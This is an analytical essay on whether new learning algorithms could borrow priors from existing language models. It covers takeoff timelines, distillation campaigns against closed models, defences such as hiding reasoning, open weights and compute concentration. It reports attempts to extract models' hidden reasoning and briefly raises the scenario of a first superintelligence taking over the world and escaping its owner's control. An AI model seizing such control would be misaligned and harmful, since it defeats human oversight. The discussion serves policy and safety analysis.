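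Byrnes concluded that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms had made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, Karpathy's small language model, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training nanochat cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to software tuning and 8 to better data.

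He thinks the case for a sudden takeoff is even stronger for brain-like AGI. It wouldn't depend on training data for its abilities, so there would be no long series of improvements to the data. Its low compute requirements would also let researchers run many more experiments. The point about data is weaker if developers borrow a prior, because they can keep improving the choice of source model, the transfer method and any model-written curriculum, which could make progress more gradual.

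Byrnes wrote the essay quickly, said he had no expertise in training LLMs, and didn't consider the comparison strong evidence. A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5x to about 10x. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques fell outside the period they had studied. Another commenter objected that the ablations used small models and so might understate the gains in large ones.

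A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It found that between 2023 and 2025 the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. That range includes improvements after pretraining, which Byrnes's 30% leaves out. Some of the fall may come from distillation, which only developers who are catching up can use.

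Innovations that work best at scale provide some support for Greenblatt's view. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations depended on large amounts of compute. If a new learning algorithm behaves the same way, its first major success will probably come on a large cluster. Earlier tests on small computers would understate what it could do and so give less warning.

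The implications for takeoff remain unclear. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, these innovations are weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much further algorithms can improve. They can also support arguments both for and against a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate.

### If language models reach a limit

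Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that AGI could come soon even if LLMs can't become AGI. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that if something has lasted *n* years, the probability that it lasts at least *t* more is *n*/(*n* + *t*). Transformers appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally important advance is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

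It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of that time went into scaling up. A company that found a new method in 2030 would already have enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. He still expects little disruption to the overall trend. As long as larger LLMs keep improving, the leading companies have no reason to risk a different approach. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try ideas they already have, before progress resumes from the same level and at the same rate.

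If the clusters already exist, a new method could use them at once, so progress might well be faster than it was when companies had to build them first. But to start from the level that LLMs had reached, the method would also need a way to carry over what those models had learned, or would have to learn fast enough to catch up within months. A borrowed prior would make that part of his forecast more plausible.

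### Training each new generation

AI systems that do AI research could speed up takeoff further, but each improved design may need a new training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow progress.

Its central assumption is that, once AI does all AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to take half as long, training runs must take half as long too. One more doubling of efficiency makes this possible, because developers can then train an equally capable model with half the compute. The cycle therefore needs six doublings instead of five, which delays the acceleration by about 20%. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number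 to two, and the delay would be proportionally much larger.

These estimates assume that training runs get shorter as research speeds up. In a spreadsheet model, Forethought instead assumed that full automation arrives while a training run still takes 100 days, or 30 in a second version. The table gives the number of months until the model's equations reach infinite capability, which in reality would mean some physical or practical limit:

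| Doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long. This delay matters most after a sudden breakthrough, because developers have had no time to shorten their training runs. A very abrupt start would therefore partly slow the progress that follows.

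If each new system could inherit its predecessor's weights, the process would move towards the no-retraining column. In this model, a borrowed prior could shorten the period after full automation to between a half and about a third of its length. But the old weights would have to fit every new design without slowing further learning, which the experiments on warm-starting and plasticity give reason to doubt. Borrowing would also save little time for a learner that takes only two weeks to train, or that keeps learning and never has to restart.

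### A toy timeline

A simple sum puts these effects together:

total time = finding the algorithm + obtaining the prior + training + engineering

The values below are illustrative, and all times are in years. Finding the algorithm takes ten years, training takes three months, and a year of engineering turns the first impressive system into a superhuman one. Searching for a prior takes either one year or twenty, and borrowing one takes six months. In the first two columns, the new algorithm does nothing impressive until the search is over, but in the third it becomes impressive halfway through.

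| | Short search | Long search, impressive only afterwards | Long search, impressive from halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the algorithm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Searching for the prior | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Training and engineering | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Total with a search | 12.25 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| Total with a borrowed prior | 11.75 | 11.75 | 11.75 |
| From impressive to superhuman, with a search | 1.25 | 1.25 | 11.25 |
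| From impressive to superhuman, with a borrowed prior | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Borrowing reduces the total by only 4% when the search is short, as Byrnes expects, and by 62% when it is long. Even the larger reduction doesn't by itself make the takeoff faster. In the second column, superhuman AI comes almost twenty years earlier, which leaves less time to prepare, but the final stage still takes 1.25 years. Borrowing removes years of visible progress only in the third column.

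Greenblatt's hybrids would make the takeoff start earlier. Suppose borrowing lets developers combine an incomplete version of the algorithm with an LLM and get impressive results two years before they have the whole algorithm. The takeoff from impressive to superhuman then lasts 2 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 years in every column. That is three times as long as with a search in the first two columns and a third as long in the last.

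The sum also assumes that the stages happen one after another. If researchers could search for a prior while still looking for the algorithm, an eight-year search would add nothing to the total, and borrowing a prior would save no time. Companies that train LLMs may already be doing something like this unintentionally, by producing possible priors before anyone has the algorithm that would use them.

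### When borrowing would be decisive

Whether borrowing changes the outcome depends on whether the new algorithm needs a prior that takes a long search to find, and on whether existing models can supply it:

| | Existing models can supply the prior | Existing models can't supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm needs a costly prior | Borrowing is decisive, because it replaces the longest stage | Developers still have to search, so the breakthrough comes late |
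| The algorithm doesn't need one | Borrowing saves some learning time, but the breakthrough doesn't depend on it | Borrowing makes no difference |

Byrnes's forecast belongs in the bottom row, although borrowing could still make takeoff smoother there if hybrids attract attention early. In the top-right cell, better LLMs might help researchers with the search but couldn't replace it.

If each answer had even odds and the answers were independent, the chance of the decisive case would be 25%. But the answers are probably related in a way that lowers that chance, because the abilities that evolution spent longest on, such as sight and movement, are the ones that models trained on text are least able to supply. The most likely exception is the set of drives that guide human learning, which might take a long search to find again but which language models can already help specify.

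## Who can obtain the priors: open weights, paid access and defences against copying

According to conclusion B, whoever holds the pretrained models and the compute will control the breakthrough. This assumes that the makers of those models can stop others from borrowing from the models, which depends on the method. Copying weights requires access to them, but using a model as a teacher or to write training material requires only its answers to prompts, which the companies sell to the public.

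### What each method needs

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained weights and run or alter the model on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers pay to send it prompts. The two kinds of access support different methods:

| Method | What the developer needs | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The weights | Yes | No |
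| Distillation on full probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible next token | Yes | No, or only for the few likeliest tokens |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probability for each token the student writes | Yes | Usually not |
| Distillation on sampled text | Written answers, preferably with reasoning | Yes | Yes, but the terms of service often forbid it |
| Synthetic curriculum | Texts, tasks and reward programs | Yes | Yes, with the same restriction |

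The methods also need very different amounts of output. Each Eureka search used 80 short programs from GPT-4, while DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used about 800,000 examples. A provider that watches for bulk copying might notice a customer who collected 800,000 worked solutions, but not one who asked for 80 programs. OpenAI generally forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. However, a provider can't see what customers do with the text afterwards.

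### How far open models trail closed ones

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including the recent Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Across dozens of tests, China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in late 2026. Most, but not all, Chinese developers release their best models openly, so the lag for open weights alone may be a little longer. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that this lag is about eight months.

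The same assessment found that the capabilities of leading models now double every four months instead of every eight months. At this pace, an eight-month lag means closed models are four times as capable as open ones on this measure, rather than twice as capable.

Test scores may also understate the gap. Phi-4's poor recall of obscure facts showed that a model can match an older one on popular tests and still have learned less about the world. That would matter to a developer looking for a prior.

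The main advantage of open weights for a borrower is that the developer can't revoke access once the files have been downloaded, as it could by blocking a customer's account. The licences are often permissive too, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation. American companies also borrow from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to produce early training data for its Inkling model.

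Future open models may be less dependable. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Giving away their best models makes it harder to earn more, so they could decide to stop. IAPS thinks that distillation from American models probably helps these companies keep up. If so, better defences at American companies would also make open models weaker.

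### Copying closed models through paid access

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it described as fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. These figures come from the companies' own investigations.

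Sixteen million exchanges are a small amount of text by the standards of pretraining. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, they come to 32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3. Distillation on this scale can teach a pretrained model better ways to reason or write code, but it can't replace pretraining. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, likewise said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that developers can use distillation to speed up or skip parts of training, but not to steal a whole model.

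That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made much stronger accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that this had greatly reduced the time and money the companies needed to train their own models. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, anyone who downloads Kimi K3 indirectly gets some of what the closed model had learned.

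ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of both. The agencies may have meant later versions, but their list does not reliably show which models DeepSeek used to train the first ones.

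Toner told the Senate that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and credited them with real innovations of their own. Bahrad Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026), draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figures. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies, yet its models are among China's strongest. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so DeepSeek may have obtained more elsewhere. Still, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the resulting model's quality. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that a student's abilities also depend on the compute available to train it.

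### OpenAI's study of hidden reasoning

Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of this reasoning and show customers a summary, partly because the full version is valuable training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes an internal study of how much difference the full version makes in training.

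The researchers started every training run from the same pretrained student model. A stronger teacher model worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and they trained students on two records of its work:

- what a customer normally sees, meaning the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools
- the same work with the teacher's exact reasoning

The researchers then tested the students on cybersecurity tasks. After this first stage, students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better than those trained on summaries. After both kinds of student had further training by reinforcement learning, the advantage mostly disappeared. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student trained on exact reasoning was ahead only with the largest amount of compute tested, and the student trained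 on summaries did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also places the remaining advantage at higher inference budgets, meaning more compute for each answer.

Student models did worse at first when the original model's reasoning was hidden, but with further training they caught up in most conditions, using only what a paying customer can see. The results therefore only partly support OpenAI's conclusion that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous cyber skills. The students may have caught up because reinforcement learning lets a student develop its own reasoning, so a summary is enough to get it started. Training on the exact reasoning may also lead a student to reason at length, which helps only when it has enough compute to do so.

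Independent research published two months earlier supports the less reassuring reading. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that seem effective right after distillation fail once the student is trained further with reinforcement learning.

Both studies concern a developer who already has a capable pretrained student and wants to add particular skills. A new learning algorithm might have no pretrained weights to start from. It would probably also learn from its own experience for a long time after the transfer, the stage at which the advantage of exact reasoning shrank.

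### Whether defences can hold

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the data taken in distillation campaigns by about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. In November, OpenAI reported that in its own automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

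Nobody outside Anthropic has audited its figure, as KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out, and a drop on Anthropic's own platform doesn't show whether the copiers gave up or went elsewhere. IBTimes UK passed on a report, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's models after Anthropic tightened its defences. No public evidence confirms this, and none of the three companies had confirmed it when the article appeared. But one would expect copiers to switch if several companies sell models of similar quality, since they can choose the least protected one.

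Even a 99% reduction might leave enough to be useful. If the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February had shrunk by 90% to 99%, between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges would have remained. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples fall within that range. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the amount of reasoning taken, not the number of exchanges, and DeepSeek's examples contained full reasoning.

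RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences are unlikely to deter distillation by themselves, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. As an invented example, suppose a company can spend $1 million on distillation to save $100 million of research and training. A defence that makes distillation ten times as expensive still leaves a profit of $90 million, and one that also halves the benefit leaves $40 million. To remove the incentive, the defence would have to raise the cost a hundredfold, or a government would have to add a large penalty. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, adds in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) that once one developer has demonstrated an ability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, so more groups can afford to try.

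Stronger defences can also reduce sales for the companies that use them. Toner warned that many of the ways to clamp down on distillation would block legitimate customers too. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million harmless requests. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic turned away business amounting to trillions of paid tokens.

The remaining route is to steal the weights. Toner described the weight file of a leading model as probably several terabytes, which makes theft difficult but possible. A successful thief would have the model's full abilities without the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training. She added that important ideas about how to design or train a model often fit into a few sentences and move between companies when researchers change jobs. If a small team discovered a new algorithm, its idea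 would be much easier to steal than the pretrained models it used.

### Whether copying is theft

American politicians often call distillation theft, but Sokhansanj argues that current law gives the term little support. He goes through the main kinds of intellectual property:

- Copyright protects a model's code, which distillation doesn't copy. It doesn't protect text written by a machine without enough human authorship.
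- Patents protect particular inventions, and training on a model's answers doesn't by itself put a patented invention to use. The leading AI companies haven't claimed that it does.
- Trade secrets are protected only if their owner makes reasonable efforts to keep them secret, and anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary answers.

The closest precedent he found is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website. That case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code, and distillation involves neither.

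Sokhansanj accepted that the trade-secret argument would be different if copiers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence of this. OpenAI supplied some at the end of September, when it announced that it had stopped a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign involved more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI attributed a core part of it to people associated with Moonshot. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI had confirmed weaknesses in its protections and then strengthened them. If a court accepted this account, OpenAI would have a stronger trade-secret claim than the ones Sokhansanj considered. Toner mentioned another possible claim, against a developer who used distillation to recreate a competitor's private training data.

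Distillation often breaks a provider's terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, is more promising than intellectual property law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act as a ban on entering parts of a computer system that are off limits to the user, not on using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Breaking the terms of service therefore generally doesn't violate the Act, but returning under a false identity after the provider has cut off access might.

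New laws have been slow to pass. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information with companies about distillation campaigns, develop defences against them and look for ways to hold those responsible to account. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses. In the same month, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would allow sanctions. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Sophie Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

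When Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) appeared in mid-October, the government had also not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. A week later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill went to a House committee. After the November elections left different parties in control of Congress and the White House, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the scope and timing of any new AI laws were uncertain.

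Think tanks disagree about how far such laws should go. IAPS argues that private companies probably can't close the gaps in enforcement without government help. The Center for Data Innovation fears that a badly written law would make ordinary academic testing a crime, or stop American developers from using distillation while foreign ones continued. CNAS (2026), which focuses on security, notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. Restrictions that covered such projects would reduce the supply of open weights inside the United States.

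### What a small team could use

None of these measures would stop a small team that had found a new learning algorithm and wanted a prior for it, because the team could download an open-weight model without an account with any of the leading companies. It could then copy the model's weights if they fitted the new design, record its full output probabilities, and use it to generate as much training data as the available hardware allowed.

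The model would be several months behind the best closed ones, but this should matter little for many purposes. In the experiments on rewriting and on weak teachers, a stronger source model often helped no more than a weaker one. If the useful part of the prior consists of general habits and concepts, a model from last year probably has most of them. The lag would matter more if the new algorithm needed an ability that only the newest models had, such as designing good tasks in an advanced science.

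Companies would also find it hard to stop a sample-efficient learner from learning from their closed models, because it needs little text. It could collect 200 million tokens, as much text as a person encounters by adulthood, in 100,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each. That is fewer than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and at an assumed $20 per million tokens it would cost $4,000. Companies have built their defences to detect much larger campaigns. The team might still break the terms of service by building a competing system, which gives it another reason to prefer open weights.

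The lag gives the owners of closed models an advantage only if someone discovers the algorithm before an open model can supply the prior. Suppose the first model good enough to supply the prior is closed, an open equivalent follows eight months later, and someone discovers the algorithm at a random time in the ten years after the closed model appears. The chance that the discovery comes before the open model is 8 in 120, or about 7%. The chance would rise to 20% if better defences stretched the lag to two years, and it is zero if today's open models are already good enough.

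But the timing of the discovery may depend on advances in the models. Toner noted that the leading companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. If finding the algorithm requires the newest of these models, the company that owns it would probably get there first, while outsiders were still months away from having a comparable model.

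## Whether the largest compute owners stay in control

Outsiders can already get a usable prior from open-weight models, so owning the best pretrained models doesn't by itself give anyone control over a new learning algorithm. The rest of conclusion B depends on compute. The companies with the largest clusters could control the breakthrough in three senses:

- being first, meaning that they build the new kind of AI before anyone else
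- staying ahead, meaning that they still have the best system after others have learned the method
- stopping others, meaning that they can prevent rivals from building or using such a system

A company can have one of these without the rest. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model in September 2024, but it couldn't stop DeepSeek from publishing the weights of a comparable one four months later.

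### Cheaper training helps large and small developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of who gains when training gets cheaper. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the performance p of the resulting AI is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts FLOP into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Together, these improvements can quickly lower the cost of reaching a given performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

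Any such improvement in efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets every developer, including the one with the biggest budget, get more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build an AI with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual, by which time the large investor has moved well beyond X.

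In this model, the largest spender is first and stays ahead but can't stop others, because X eventually reaches everyone. The result assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers benefit equally from each improvement, and that they can use only models they trained themselves. Relaxing the first two assumptions increases the leaders' advantage, because leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their discoveries secret. Relaxing the third reduces it, because a developer who releases a model's weights lets others skip the training. A small developer who borrows a prior skips only part of the work, since it doesn't have to search for the prior but still has to train the new system.

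### A worked example with a costly prior

Suppose a small developer has 10^22 FLOP of compute and a large one has 10^26. A dangerous capability requires 10^24 effective FLOP, measured by the old algorithm's efficiency. At first, only the large developer can reach it. Then someone publishes an algorithm that is 100 times as efficient. The small developer now has 10^24 effective FLOP, just enough for the dangerous capability. The large developer has 10^28, which is still 10,000 times as much as the small one.

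Now suppose that the algorithm works only with a prior that takes 10^25 FLOP to find. The table shows the effective FLOP available to each developer:

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 10^22 | 10^26 |
| New algorithm, no prior needed | 10^24 | 10^28 |
| New algorithm, each developer must find the prior | 10^22 (can't afford it, so keeps the old algorithm) | 9 × 10^27 |
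| New algorithm, prior borrowed at no cost | 10^24 | 10^28 |

Finding the prior takes a tenth of the large developer's compute but a thousand times the small developer's. If every developer has to find it, only those with more than about 10^25 FLOP gain from the new algorithm. The rest do better with the old one, which reaches the dangerous capability at 10^24 FLOP. If developers can borrow the prior, the new algorithm reaches that capability at 10^22 FLOP, so every developer with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can now build the dangerous system.

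An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, so eight of them need about five weeks for 10^22 FLOP. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs about $17,000, while 10^24 FLOP costs $1.7 million and 10^25 costs $17 million. Borrowing from existing models would therefore make the search affordable for individuals and university groups, whereas a well-funded start-up could have paid for it without borrowing.

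Borrowing also takes some compute. To fit within 10^22 FLOP, the transfer must use less than a thousandth of the compute that the search would take. The SpikingBrain2.0 and HypeNet conversions stayed below that fraction of the compute used to train the original models, but the two first-generation SpikingBrain conversions did not.

### When a lead in compute stops mattering

The example assumes that more effective compute always increases ability. Suppose instead that it adds nothing useful beyond 10^25 effective FLOP. The large developer stops there, and the small one, at 10^24, catches up with one more tenfold gain in efficiency. Programs that read handwritten digits followed a similar pattern, passing 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little to improve. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders can still keep their customers by building AI into products that people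 already use. In direct contests such as financial trading, even a small lead can be very valuable.

A lead gives less protection where attack is easier than defence. Even an excellent protein model may not help find an antidote to a poison designed with a slightly weaker model. A developer with 10^28 effective FLOP could still be unable to undo the harm done by one with 10^24.

The example also fails if the first developer to succeed can block the rest, perhaps by disabling their computers or persuading a government to ban their work. Who succeeds first then matters more than who has the largest budget. Suppose the small developer discovers the algorithm, already has the prior and keeps both secret. It has 10^24 effective FLOP, while the large developer still has 10^26 with the old algorithm, so the small developer is behind by a factor of 100. To catch up, it would need an algorithm 10,000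 times as efficient as the old one, instead of 100 times.

Byrnes's forecast doesn't fit this comparison, because he thinks no amount of compute will turn an LLM into a superintelligence. If he is right, a small team could be first and far ahead until its method leaked or a larger developer found it independently. After that, a larger developer could train bigger systems and run more of them.

### What a large cluster adds to research

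AI developers use compute for experiments as well as final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model.

If a full test of a brain-like algorithm took 10^22 FLOP, the large developer in the example could run 10,000 times as many tests as the small developer. This would help most if researchers already had the right design and needed to find good settings by trial and error, and much less if they were missing a principle and didn't know what to test. Cunningham and colleagues report inconclusive results from an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute.

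The history of LLMs suggests that small developers can make important discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. In 2017, Google researchers trained the larger of the original transformers in three and a half days on eight chips. But Google was one of the world's largest owners of compute and could then scale up the result. Barnett also found that the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations doubled every year.

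A large cluster also allows a larger first attempt, which is why Greenblatt expects the first success to come from one.

Large developers can also use their own models for research. From the productivity gains reported for AI engineers, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. They think the figure has been rising. At 15% per point, progress would accelerate even without more staff or computers.

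A company gains an advantage over its rivals only from models that the rivals can't use. If each point raises research productivity by 9%, compounded, an unreleased model five points better than anything on sale would make its owner's research about 54% more productive. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on reported gains, and outsiders have little direct evidence of what the models contribute. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish better measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produced.

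They also expect AI to help most with improvements that are quick to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. A new learning algorithm is probably one of the harder cases, because its value may not be clear until it has trained a model for a long time. The largest companies' models might therefore speed up most of their research without giving them much of a lead in finding such an algorithm.

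### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

In the worked example, the new algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by 100, but real innovations may help large developers more. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. Extending these trends gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models and about 350 at the scale of 2023 models.

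They estimate that, with other innovations included, progress between 2012 and 2023 was worth a factor of about 3,400 to a developer training with 10^22 FLOP. For a developer training with 10^16 FLOP, it may have been worth a factor of only about 20, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. They conclude that better algorithms have helped the largest developers most.

Suppose the new algorithm in the example followed a similar pattern, with a gain of 100 at 10^22 FLOP that doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^26 FLOP the gain would be 1,600. The large developer's lead would grow from 10,000-fold to 160,000-fold, but the small developer would still reach the dangerous capability.

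The evidence for this pattern is limited. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, found little sign of the pattern. Some versions of its statistical model allowed for innovations that change how quickly performance improves with scale, but their contribution was so small that the version used for the main results omits them. It compared published models that differed in many ways, while Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments on far smaller ones.

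Most of the scale-dependent gain also comes from a single change, from LSTMs to transformers. Companies with large clusters look for methods that work well on large clusters, so the pattern may partly reflect what they chose to develop. The pattern is weak evidence about a brain-like algorithm, and Byrnes considers the scaling curves of current models irrelevant to such an algorithm.

### Tens of thousands of possible builders

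Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch once the new method is known and developed, because he estimates that training will take about one gaming graphics card. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that progress towards such a method depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish openly. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that the idea isn't worth discussing.

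If he is right about compute, owning the largest cluster won't let a company stop others, but it could still help the company stay ahead. By his estimate, one card can also run one AGI at human speed, so a team with ten cards would have ten artificial researchers while a company with a million would have a million. He expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs when AGI arrives, and the small team won't own most of those chips.

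The first such system might also end the competition. Byrnes worries that a superintelligence could get the chance to take over the world by itself, regardless of who built it. The tens of thousands of other possible builders might then never build their own, and the first system's owner would lose control along with everyone else.

Sytsma's economic model for RAND describes a slower loss of control. Each potential user compares the value of a dangerous capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the number of users who find it worth acquiring grows faster than the number governments will tolerate. Governments have to monitor or stop the rest, which may eventually take more effort than they can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same.

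In this model, measures such as export controls delay access to the capability by making it more expensive. If the cost falls threefold each year, a control that raises it tenfold delays access by about two years. A new algorithm that cut the cost a hundredfold would immediately lower it as much as four years of ordinary progress would, which is twice the delay from the control. If small developers also needed a prior and could borrow it, their costs would fall even further.

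### Start-ups as a present-day test

Several start-ups are trying to build systems that learn from less data or from their own experience. They are a rough test of whether a new kind of learner would have to come from the largest laboratories.

Flapping Airplanes is the company closest to the proposal. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models. To narrow the gap, Flapping Airplanes is considering new training objectives and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. It wants its systems to learn without "ingesting half the internet", which suggests less reliance on the data behind LLMs but doesn't rule out using an existing model. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* reports that the company raised the $1 billion nine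 months after launching with $180 million. The company is also writing software that keeps graphics chips busy more of the time.

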